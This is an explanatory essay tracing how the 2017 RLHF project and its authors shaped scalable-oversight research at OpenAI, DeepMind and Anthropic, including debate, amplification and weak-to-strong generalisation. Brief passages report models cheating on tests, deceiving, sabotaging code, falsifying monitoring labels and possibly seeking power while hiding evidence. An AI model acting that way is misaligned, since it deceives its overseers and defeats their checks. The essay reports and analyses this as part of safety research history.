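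That same year, Leike told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that this kind of AI-assisted evaluation was a natural continuation of RLHF. He grouped recursive reward modelling, from his DeepMind years, with debate and amplification, which Irving and Christiano had favoured at OpenAI.

Jan Leike moved to Anthropic to work on three subjects that had been part of his plans at OpenAI the year before. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* quotes his announcement that he would "work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research". Weak-to-strong generalisation means training a capable model under a weaker supervisor and checking whether it learns more than the supervisor could teach it.

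These ideas were already at Anthropic when Leike arrived. Bai and colleagues had linked Constitutional AI to debate and amplification in 2022. Leike may have chosen the company because its plans were already similar to his own.

His concerns have also changed. In *Alignment is not solved*, his blog post of January 2026, he recalls the years when reinforcement learning "became a much bigger deal". It was not obvious to him beforehand that alignment would hold up as that training grew. He lists worrying signs in earlier models, including cheating on test cases by Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and deception by OpenAI's o1. These problems concern reinforcement learning in general, whether the reward comes from people or from a program.

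The other careers show much less continuity. After the 2017 experiments, Brown led the engineering of GPT-3, worked on Anthropic's reinforcement learning systems, and then moved to computing infrastructure. Christiano stopped doing practical work on RLHF when he left OpenAI. He had always regarded it as a first step, so leaving it to others once it worked was consistent with his original aims.

### The power to pay for it

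Researchers who move bring their skills and plans, but their new employer has to provide the budget. Two of the six were senior enough to influence budgets themselves. In 2017 Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief scientist, was responsible for its safety work and helped decide what the company should focus on. Amodei was Christiano's manager at OpenAI. At Anthropic he gained authority over the whole company, which may have done more for RLHF there than his knowledge of training, because he could put money and engineers into a method he had worked on since 2017 without first persuading a sceptical boss.

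Leike's authority at OpenAI was something others could take back. In 2023 the company promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to Superalignment, the project he led with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Leike told Wiblin that this was far more than triple what OpenAI had previously invested in alignment, and he took it as proof that the company was serious, since nobody had forced it to make the promise. But he also explained that the computing power was for work on the problem in general, and that other teams might use a lot of it. Less than a year later he resigned. CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He could take his research plans to Anthropic, but not the computing power OpenAI had promised.

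In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's operating company. He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices at both organisations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation itself says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He had held a comparable position at Anthropic as one of the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

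In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano writes that developers now use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could lead the agents to seek power and hide evidence of what they have done. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the following year and 15 per cent over three years, but warns that these figures only express his personal beliefs. He does not think that OpenAI, or the industry, is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He hopes OpenAI will improve its safeguards, be more open about risks and, where necessary, slow development. He did not return to promote RLHF, which appears only in the Foundation's description of his past work.

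### Why the careers can't prove cause

The comparison of dates relies on publications, which appear well after the work begins. Irving's team at OpenAI started in 2018 and published in September 2019, and the prototype that Christiano and Radford built in 2017 never became a paper. If DeepMind had a similar delay, work on GopherCite would have begun close to Leike's departure, perhaps before it. So Leike may have done some of the groundwork for Sparrow, even though it came out more than a year and a half after he left. He could still have contributed something at DeepMind that only appeared later, although the dates rule out that he started RLHF at OpenAI or Anthropic.

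The six also knew one another and cared about the same problems before they wrote the paper. Leike and Legg had both written their doctorates under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of very general learning machines, and Amodei and Christiano had worked together on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. People with such interests would probably have looked for jobs at the few companies that took those problems seriously even without the 2017 project. Their shared interests could therefore explain both where they went and what those companies worked on.

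A proper test would compare laboratories that hired some of the six with similar ones that hired none. DeepSeek is the closest example of a laboratory that hired none. None of the six is known to have worked there, yet it trained the finished R1 partly with learned reward models of human preferences. Its researchers could learn the method from published papers, including several by the six. But one company that started years after the others can't show what OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have done in 2019 or 2022 with different staff.

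## How much of the three labs' safety agendas comes from this project?

The 2017 method could only be as good as its human evaluators' judgment, a limit OpenAI acknowledged after they misread what the robot hand was doing. Better visual cues solved that problem, but nothing so simple would help a person judge an economic policy or a very large computer program.

In 2018 five of the six authors (all except Brown) co-wrote three proposals for dealing with this limit. Christiano and Amodei worked on iterated amplification and debate at OpenAI, and Leike, Legg and Martic worked on recursive reward modelling at DeepMind. In all three, AI systems help a person supervise work that the person could not judge alone.

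### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses questions too big for one person to answer, such as what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. A person splits the question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of an AI system, and combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round the copies are slightly better, so the person can use them to answer a slightly harder question, and the system learns from that answer too.

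In one of their test tasks, a table assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. The goal is to find the sum over all strings that match `0**1**`, where a star can be either digit, so 16 strings match. The coordinator can replace the first star with 0 and then with 1, ask the system for the sum of each half, and add the two. If the system returns 3 and −1, it then trains on 2 as the answer to the original question. The system's early answers are useless, but the coordinator can look up a string without stars unaided. Once the system has learned to do that, it can help with questions that have one star, then two.

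On five such tasks, the system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of the coordinator's decisions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions this way, because a program played the coordinator.

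Amplification reuses one part of the 2017 design, a network that predicts what a person would do. In amplification, it learns to predict how the coordinator splits questions and combines answers, which saves human time. The network has to keep learning because the system's answers keep changing. The 2017 team continued to collect comparisons during training for the same reason.

The rest of the method is different, because the system learned by imitation, with no reward model or reinforcement learning, although its designers expected many applications to learn a reward function from the combined answers. They also named another closely related technique, expert iteration, in which a program improves by learning to imitate the results of its own longer search. The game-playing program AlphaZero resembles this technique.

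### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a person judges which one gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows why this might be true. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, claims that there are 26 primes up to 100. There are 25, but the judge has no time to check a hundred numbers. Alice has to say how many are in each half. There are 15 up to 50 and 10 above it, so she has to exaggerate one of these figures, perhaps by claiming 11 for the upper half. Bob, her opponent, points to that half and makes her split it again. After about seven splits, Alice is defending the claim that a single number,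 such as 91, is prime. The judge only has to check that number, and can reject the claim because 91 is 7 × 13.

Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only do quick checks on finished answers can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can supervise problems in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. They described this as an analogy, since human judges are fallible and trained systems don't play perfectly.

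Their one experiment used no human judges either. An image classifier acted as the judge and had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by the two debaters. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. These debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport one, whereas a debater using words can make something up.

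Debate would reuse the 2017 reward model almost unchanged. People would not have time to judge every debate, so Irving and his co-authors proposed training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They thought this model could be less capable than the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one.

### Recursive reward modelling

The DeepMind proposal stays closest to the original method. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggested using reward models to train assistants, and then having the assistants help people train the next system. They used the example of an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take far too long, so the training would go like this:

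1. People train assistants on smaller jobs, such as summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. Each assistant learns from a reward model fitted to human feedback.
2. The novelist system writes a book. A person judges it with the help of the assistants' reports.
3. A reward model learns from these judgements, and the novelist trains against it.
4. Systems trained in this way help people judge the next, harder task.

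Steps 1 and 3 contain the whole 2017 method: human feedback, a learned reward model, reinforcement learning, and new feedback as the agent improves. Leike and colleagues cited the 2017 paper and its Atari follow-up as evidence that an agent learns to exploit a reward model once people stop correcting the reward model.

They also described how the scheme could fail. Together, the assistants have to check every aspect of the work. If none of them checks whether a novel's ending makes sense, the system writing the novel can give it any ending. Small mistakes by one set of assistants might also grow in the systems they help to train, and the researchers did not know how to rule this out. The proposal assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, which is not always true. A yes-or-no answer, for example, may be as hard to check as to work out unless the system also has to explain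 it. They called the paper a research direction and warned against treating it as a plan that would solve the problem.

The three proposals overlap a good deal. Leike and his co-authors described recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification and took their complexity argument from the debate paper.

Although debate, recursive reward modelling and amplification all appeared after the 2017 paper, some of the thinking behind them was older. Christiano writes that debate and recursive reward modelling "build directly on RLHF", but he was already interested in methods such as amplification and had built RLHF partly as a step towards them.

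### From DeepMind's proposal to OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) is the clearest case of a lab agenda built on the 2017 method. Leike wrote it with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu about a year and a half after he joined the company. They planned to train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other systems, and train them to do alignment research. They did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence, but called it "a core building block" for the proposals that excited them most, which were recursive reward modelling, debate and amplification. They said their main direction was based on recursive reward modelling, which Leike had proposed at DeepMind.

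The document reports an experiment on the central assumption, that AI help makes people better judges. OpenAI trained a model to criticise its own answers on a summarising task. People who saw the criticisms found 50 per cent more flaws on average, and the criticisms also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but wrong. This supports the first step of recursive reward modelling but doesn't test the recursion, in which one generation of assistants helps to train the next. OpenAI also warned that AI help could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

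OpenAI knew of no solution that would keep working however capable AI became. It hoped instead to build a system that could do alignment research better than people could, while people checked the results. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made this the goal of Leike and Sutskever's team, with a deadline of four years. The plan had three steps:

- **Training:** use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and study how models behave on tasks that nobody can supervise.
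- **Checking:** search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
- **Stress-testing:** deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the other techniques catch them.

Only the first step comes from the 2018 proposals, but when Leike described the automated researcher to Filan, it still sounded like RLHF. A person would judge each small piece of work by whether it looked like a good direction, rather than wait years to find out whether the project had succeeded. Leike believed that checking research this way would be much easier than doing it.

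### A weak teacher and a strong student

The study of unsupervised tasks led to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper co-authored by Leike, Sutskever and others. People supervising a superhuman system would be weaker than the system they were training. To imitate this, the researchers trained a large language model on labels from a much smaller one, including its mistakes. They hoped the labels would draw out abilities the larger model already had.

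Researchers measure the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score)

The student's best score is the one it gets after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher scores 60 and the student's best score is 80. If the student scores 75 after training on the teacher's faulty labels, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

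Students usually did better than their teachers. GPT-4 nearly matched GPT-3.5 on language tasks after learning from a model about as capable as GPT-2, with an extra training term that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. Results were much worse for students trained as reward models for ChatGPT, which usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. The researchers concluded that RLHF might work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

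Weak-to-strong generalisation therefore responds to the same limit as the 2018 proposals. Debate and recursive reward modelling are meant to improve the judge, while researchers working on weak-to-strong generalisation accept a poor judge and hope the student will outperform it. The basic experiment needs only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not depend technically on the 2017 method.

### What Anthropic did with these ideas

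Anthropic's early work on scalable oversight included more than Constitutional AI. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a November 2022 paper with a small demonstration in which people did better at a task with help from a language model.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from January 2025, has a section on scalable oversight that is close to a summary of the 2018 proposals. It compares an AI system to a student whose tests are marked by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to write answers that get high marks even when it knows they are wrong. One suggested remedy is recursive oversight, in which researchers train assistants on an imperfect reward such as human approval, use the assistants to produce a better reward, and then repeat the process. This has the same structure as recursive reward modelling. Another suggestion is weak-to-strong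 generalisation, for which the section cites OpenAI's paper.

The list is a better guide to what Anthropic's researchers considered important than to how they spent their time. They wrote it for people outside the company and included many subjects that Anthropic did not have the capacity to pursue.

In April 2026 Anthropic combined weak-to-strong generalisation with OpenAI's old goal of an automated researcher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Two of the five authors, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper.

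Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, with a student model of 4 billion parameters and a teacher of half a billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. In the earlier example, where the teacher scored 60 and the student could reach 80, these results would be scores of about 65 and 79. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

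That result is impressive, but it came from two small models, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the method on a production model. The agents could also measure their progress against known correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a superhuman system.

The follow-up in August avoided the problem of judging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because benchmarks could show whether a method worked, and contrasted them with tasks that are hard to supervise,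 such as research on scalable oversight. Automated alignment research has therefore advanced furthest on problems where the limit that worried the 2017 team hardly applies.

Much of Anthropic's recent safety work concerns other matters. Of the 19 articles listed in the blog's index for January to July 2026, two are about training models beyond what a supervisor can reliably judge, and at least seven are about testing, auditing or monitoring models, judging by their summaries. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October the company met a goal of building an automated system that finds ways round the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as outside bounty hunters do. None of this work requires a reward model trained on human preferences.

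Anthropic's Alignment team, which does much of this research, still describes its aim on its web page as keeping models helpful, honest and harmless, which is how Askell and colleagues defined alignment in 2021. Its newest report, from 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use.

### Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind aims for "amplified oversight", which means judging an AI system's output as well as a person could who understood all the system's reasons and had unlimited time to think about them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the lab's public alignment agenda, gives the example of a person who might reject a brilliant move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because it looks like a mistake. AI systems help to identify the reasons, and researchers break questions that are too hard to supervise into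 ones that people can probably handle.

The last idea is close to iterated amplification. Legg and Tom Everitt, two of the document's many authors, also co-wrote the 2018 recursive reward modelling paper.

GopherCite and Sparrow were DeepMind's earliest large experiments on helping people judge a model's answers. Their main results are measures of answer quality, and don't show how much the quotations improved the raters' judgments.

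In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate more directly, using language models as debaters and weaker language models as judges. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had been assigned an answer at random. They were also more accurate than judges who answered alone when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not see, but the results on other tasks were mixed. These findings support debate less strongly than seemed likely after the 2018 image experiment, and they do not show how well human judges would do.

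Debate research has also spread beyond the three labs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came from a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute, and cites the original proposal and several later papers that Irving co-wrote. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether judges respond to the wrong things, such as style. It prompts a language model to change the style of a speech while keeping the evidence and conclusion fixed. If style alone can change a verdict, a dishonest debater has an advantage that the prime-number example leaves out.

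### Sorting the links

The three labs' safety agendas share more than scalable oversight, and their connections to the 2017 project vary. A method may depend technically on RLHF, or some of the same people may have worked on both. The method and RLHF may also share an earlier source, usually *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Some subjects began separately from the project.

| Shared item | Kind of link | Main evidence |
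|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | Technical dependence; same authors | Repeats the whole 2017 method; Leike worked on it at DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Debate | Partial technical dependence; same authors | A reward model would replace most human judges |
| Iterated amplification | Same authors; earlier common source | Christiano's interest in it helped motivate the 2017 project |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Same authors | Leike worked on it at OpenAI and Anthropic; the basic experiment uses only supervised fine-tuning |
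| Automated alignment research | Same authors | Leike helped to plan it at OpenAI and worked on it at Anthropic |
| Work on reward hacking | Earlier common source | *Concrete Problems* described it in 2016 |
| Interpretability | Separate origin | Olah and others had begun by 2015 |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Separate origin; one author in common | Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) helped to establish it |
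| AI control | Separate origin; some people in common | Needs no human comparisons |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network. In 2015, two years before the preferences paper, Chris Olah and two colleagues at Google published images that showed what an image-recognition network had learned to detect. Olah, who was not one of the six, later led interpretability research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic, so this subject also moved between labs with a researcher. OpenAI admitted in 2022, after he had left, that it was underinvesting in the area. Interpretability research doesn't need human comparisons. Its only personal connection to the 2017 project is that Olah had written *Concrete Problems* with Amodei and Christiano.

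Dangerous-capability testing is harder to classify. Its technical origins are separate, because it measures what a model is able to do, such as help build a weapon or copy itself to another computer, whereas the 2017 method is for learning what people want. But Christiano, one of the six, helped to spread the practice after he had stopped working on RLHF. The testing team at his organization, ARC, was one of the first, and it examined early versions of both GPT-4 and Claude. In 2023 he also co-wrote a paper on testing models for extreme risks with lead author Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and others from OpenAI and Anthropic.

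AI control has a similar history. It means restricting and monitoring a model so closely that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In its 2025 list, Anthropic traces several of the monitoring methods to a 2023 paper by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, including Buck Shlegeris, who had written the amplification paper with Christiano and Amodei. Despite this overlap in people, control does not depend on any particular training method, because it starts from the possibility that training has failed.

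### Common ancestry or common problems?

The agendas might be alike just because the labs build similar models and face the same problems. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. Any company whose models do such things has a reason to study that behavior, whoever its founders were. The labs also read one another's papers, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

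This explanation works well for testing, monitoring and protection against misuse. Those subjects grew as models became able to act on their own, and little in them resembles the 2017 project. The explanation also accounts for the labs' interest in scalable oversight, since all three have trouble checking difficult work.

It does not explain their choice of solutions as well. A researcher who notices that people can't judge a long program has no obvious reason to stage a debate about it, or to train a chain of assistants with reward models. Yet OpenAI named debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling together in 2022, Anthropic's recursive oversight is structured like recursive reward modelling, and DeepMind has run experiments on debate. Five of the 2017 authors had co-written the original proposals for these methods, and several of them later held senior positions at the labs that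 adopted the ideas. Some of this resemblance could have come from researchers reading published papers, without anyone moving between labs, but the same small group would still have written those papers.

Work inherited from the project makes up a limited share of each lab's agenda. Scalable oversight is one of five main subjects on Anthropic's 2025 list, leaving aside a miscellaneous section. At Google DeepMind, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counts amplified oversight as one of seven safety teams or groups, alongside others for interpretability, risk assessment and loss of control. In OpenAI's Superalignment plan, scalable oversight was half of the first of three steps. These counts leave out budgets and staff numbers, so they can't give a percentage, but they suggest that most of what the three labs now call safety research has other origins.

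## Would the labs have reached the same method without this project?

By June 2017, researchers had been training agents on human judgements for more than a decade. Christiano and colleagues listed ten earlier works on reinforcement learning from ratings or rankings, and most parts of their own method appear somewhere in that literature.

### Approval at the press of a button

Brad Knox and Peter Stone developed one of the closest early relatives of RLHF, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), at the University of Texas at Austin. In TAMER, a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example by pressing a button. The agent trains a model to predict this feedback for each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

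Suppose a Tetris piece could land in three places, and the model predicts feedback from the trainer of 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5. The agent chooses the first place. If the trainer disapproves, the prediction for similar moves falls, and next time the agent may try something else. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) reported that its agent cleared an average of more than 50 lines by its third game. The best programs that learned without a trainer needed about ten times as long.

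TAMER therefore had a learned model of human approval nine years before the Atari experiments. It differs from RLHF in how the agent uses that model. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the total reward it will collect in future, whereas a TAMER agent considers only the next bit of feedback. Knox and Stone (2009) argued in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that this was enough, because an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead. The agent then needs much less practice, but it relies on the trainer to know which actions will bring good results later. The 2017 agents had to learn this themselves, over millions of steps that nobody watched.

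Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, so the same behaviour earns less approval over time. TAMER still used scores and kept updating its model. Christiano later gave this drift in standards as a reason to ask for comparisons instead of scores.

### Comparisons before 2017

Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues had a different objection to numerical rewards. In medicine, a designer training a treatment policy has to decide how many points to subtract when a patient dies. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) explains in its summary of the work that any figure is fairly arbitrary, and that only trial and error can show how it affects the policy. Fürnkranz's group published an alternative in 2011 and 2012 that ranks the available actions. The system tries each one, carries on under its current policy, and learns which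 actions tend to lead to better endings.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli pointed out that the 2011 version never consulted an expert and relied on a known reward. Their own method learned entirely from an expert's choices. The agent showed the expert two short clips that started from the same situation, and the expert picked the one closer to the desired behaviour. In a bicycle-riding task, each clip lasted a few seconds.

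Their program keeps a collection of policies that the expert might have in mind. For each candidate, it measures how far each clip is from what that policy would have done, and predicts the expert's choice from the difference:

P(A over B) = Φ((distance of B − distance of A) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and σ sets how often the expert makes mistakes. If clip A is at a distance of 2 and clip B at 3, and σ is 1, the candidate predicts that the expert will pick A 84 per cent of the time. Candidates that predict the answers well become more credible. The program can also choose its questions by drawing two credible candidates and asking only where they behave differently, which could be much more efficient than asking at random.

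Christiano and colleagues wrote that their way of collecting feedback closely follows that of Wilson and his co-authors. But Wilson's team had no reward model and did no reinforcement learning, and their expert was a program that already knew the target policy.

The overall design of the 2017 method has a closer precedent in France. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarms of robots in mind. What matters there is the behaviour of the whole swarm, so an engineer can hardly write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do. An expert can still watch and say which attempt was better. Their method repeats three steps:

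1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert says whether this attempt was better than the best one so far.
3. The robot updates its model of the expert's preferences and searches for a policy that the model rates more highly.

The model is a weighted sum of the share of time the robot spends in each state. Suppose there are two states, moving freely and pushing against a wall, with learned weights of 1 and −1. An attempt with 70 per cent free movement scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one with 90 per cent scores 0.8. In practice the program automatically grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into many states.

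On two small test problems, driving a car up a hill and dosing a cancer drug, the method needed about 15 rankings to match a system that had seen an expert demonstration. A program did the ranking here too. The policies were neural networks, but the larger one had only 397 parameters.

In 2014 Akrour and colleagues added a model of the user's mistakes. They assumed that people err only when two attempts are close in quality, whereas the 2017 team assumed a constant rate of random answers. Akrour's group also found that a program that underestimates its user's competence learns more slowly and keeps showing poor attempts, which are hard to tell apart, so the user makes more mistakes.

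| Work | What the judge sees | What the system learns | Judge in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, 2008–2009 | The agent's latest actions, which get a score | A model of the trainer's feedback | People |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Two short clips | Which policies the expert may want | A program |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | A whole attempt and the best one so far | A weighted sum of features | A program |
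| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Two short clips | A neural reward model | People, and a program for comparison |

### Inventors or popularisers?

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as the 2012 and 2014 papers by Akrour's group, and described scale as their key contribution. The earlier tasks had at most four degrees of freedom or a small number of discrete states, while the 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom and the Atari agents worked from pixels. Comparing short clips instead of whole attempts also mattered. The 2017 team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time.

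The 2017 project did not invent the idea of learning a reward from human comparisons and then optimising it. It appears to have been the first to train a deep reinforcement learning agent with a neural reward model while real people were still supplying the comparisons of clips used to fit that model. "Helped invent" is a fair description if RLHF means the modern version with deep networks, and Amodei's description of himself as a co-inventor is defensible in that sense.

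It is true but incomplete to say that the 2017 project popularised learning from human preferences. Wilson's and Akrour's experiments had left open whether the approach would work with large networks and careless human judges, and the 2017 team showed that it could. The later language papers have a better claim to have made RLHF popular, since most people who have heard of it heard of it through ChatGPT.

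Some of the dispute is about what "RLHF" means. As one commenter on Christiano's 2023 post noted, some people use the term only for training with PPO against a reward model, while others include any reinforcement learning in which people supply the reward signal. The broad definition covers systems older than TAMER that Knox and Stone described, such as Cobot, a software agent that used people's feedback in an online social world as a reward. Even the 2017 paper falls outside the narrow definition, because its agents used A2C and TRPO.

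### Who else was close?

If several groups were about to do the same thing, RLHF would probably have appeared without the project, though perhaps later. The best example is *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which appeared three months after the project's paper. *Deep TAMER* combined Knox and Stone's framework with a deep neural network, and Stone was a co-author. The network learned to predict a trainer's feedback from the screen of the Atari game Bowling. To allow for human reaction time, the method applied each piece of feedback to what the agent had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.

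Warnell and his co-authors trained an agent to play Bowling with fifteen minutes of human feedback, and it often outscored its own trainer. Standard deep reinforcement learning scored only 35 to 70 out of a possible 270, even after days of training. They cited the 2017 preferences paper as similar work and named two differences. Their agent did not need a simulator running in the background, and it learned in a few thousand steps, few enough to run on a laptop, instead of about ten million.

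Deep TAMER, which grew out of the older TAMER work, shows that a second group had trained deep networks on human feedback independently of the OpenAI–DeepMind project. The work covered only one game, however, and the agent still chose its actions by the immediate approval it expected. It is unclear whether that group would have gone on to use comparisons and long unsupervised practice.

Language researchers were also getting close, mostly for reasons of their own:

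- **Translation with simulated ratings.** In July 2017 Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber described machine translation as a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback". They trained a translation system on simulated ratings with deliberate human-like flaws. The ratings served directly as the reward, so there was no reward model to borrow from the 2017 project.
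- **Translation with human ratings.** Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler (2018) did fit a reward model to human judgements and used it to train a translation system. They cited the 2017 paper and tried its formula for comparisons. Their best results came from five-point ratings of just 800 translations, which do not need the formula.
- **Dialogue.** Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on signs of approval in the user's own messages, such as positive wording. This continued Jaques's earlier work on the KL penalty and needed no comparisons.
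- **Summaries.** Florian Böhm and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward model to human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and trained a summariser against it. Their paper came out in the same month as OpenAI's first on language. The ratings were a fixed set, so the method did not need the 2017 project's system for collecting feedback during training.

By September 2019, people outside the project had a reward model for text, reinforcement learning against it, and the KL penalty. Kreutzer's group had read the 2017 paper, and by 2019 any researcher in this area could have, so these are not clean cases of independent discovery. But they show that the idea could have been applied to language by several routes. None of these groups had a pretrained model on the scale of GPT-2 or GPT-3, or a plan to train a general assistant this way.

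### Christiano and Habryka disagree

The sharpest public argument about the project's effect was in January and February 2023, in the comments on Christiano's post defending his work on RLHF. His main opponent was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. Both men worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so for them a method that makes AI more profitable sooner has a downside.

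Habryka thought RLHF was roughly the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. People had struggled to make commercial chatbots because they could not stop them from saying embarrassing things, and RLHF gave developers finer control than collecting good examples would have. He did not accept that somebody else would soon have done it. A year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own version, apart from Anthropic, which he did not count. (The gap was in fact about two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

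He also thought the defense of RLHF research was inconsistent. He recalled that in earlier conversations people had justified the research by saying it probably wouldn't happen otherwise, and he argued that they couldn't also excuse its side effects by saying it would have happened anyway.

Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to build RLHF. He wanted to have it before it mattered commercially, so that research on the next problems could begin earlier. His example of someone who would have built it was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away from RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it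 was removing a commercial obstacle. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to the free chat window and to the public not knowing how good language models had already become. He thought the public would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, and that training a model to imitate good dialogues would have worked nearly as well as RLHF.

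DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow are weak evidence against Habryka's point about other laboratories, because Irving worked on both. Google's LaMDA is a better test because nobody on its team co-wrote the 2017 paper. LaMDA used no reinforcement learning, which supports Habryka's point, but it did filter replies by predicted human ratings. Christiano had said that if people did not adopt RLHF, the most likely reason would be that "hackier alternatives work just as well", and LaMDA's filters look like such an alternative.

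### Two versions of GPT-3.5

Two models that OpenAI sold to developers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, offer at least a partial measure of how much RLHF adds over imitation. Commenters believed both came from the same GPT-3.5 base. OpenAI trained 002 to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and trained 003 with PPO against a reward model. It released 003 a few days before ChatGPT.

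Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested "real but modest effects". A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed, and had noticed a far bigger jump from the original GPT-3 to 002. But 002 had a better base model as well as new training. Another commenter had found 002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and, on the day ChatGPT came out, thought it clearly better at dialogue.

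These are impressions, and the two models may also have differed in their data. In the better-controlled InstructGPT experiment, labellers preferred the RLHF model to the supervised one in 73 per cent of comparisons, a larger gap than "nearly as well" suggests. However, the supervised InstructGPT model had learned from answers written by people, whereas 002 learned from the best model outputs, which may be a stronger form of imitation.

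Either way, 002 is a poor stand-in for a world without the project's ideas, because people had selected everything it was trained to imitate. Comparing it with 003 tests whether a developer that already has human judgements also needs a reward model and PPO. It can't show what would have happened if nobody had thought to collect those judgements. Direct preference optimisation, which came out a few months after the exchange, strengthens the case that developers can do without the reinforcement learning step. But Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the RLHF objective, so it might not have existed without RLHF.

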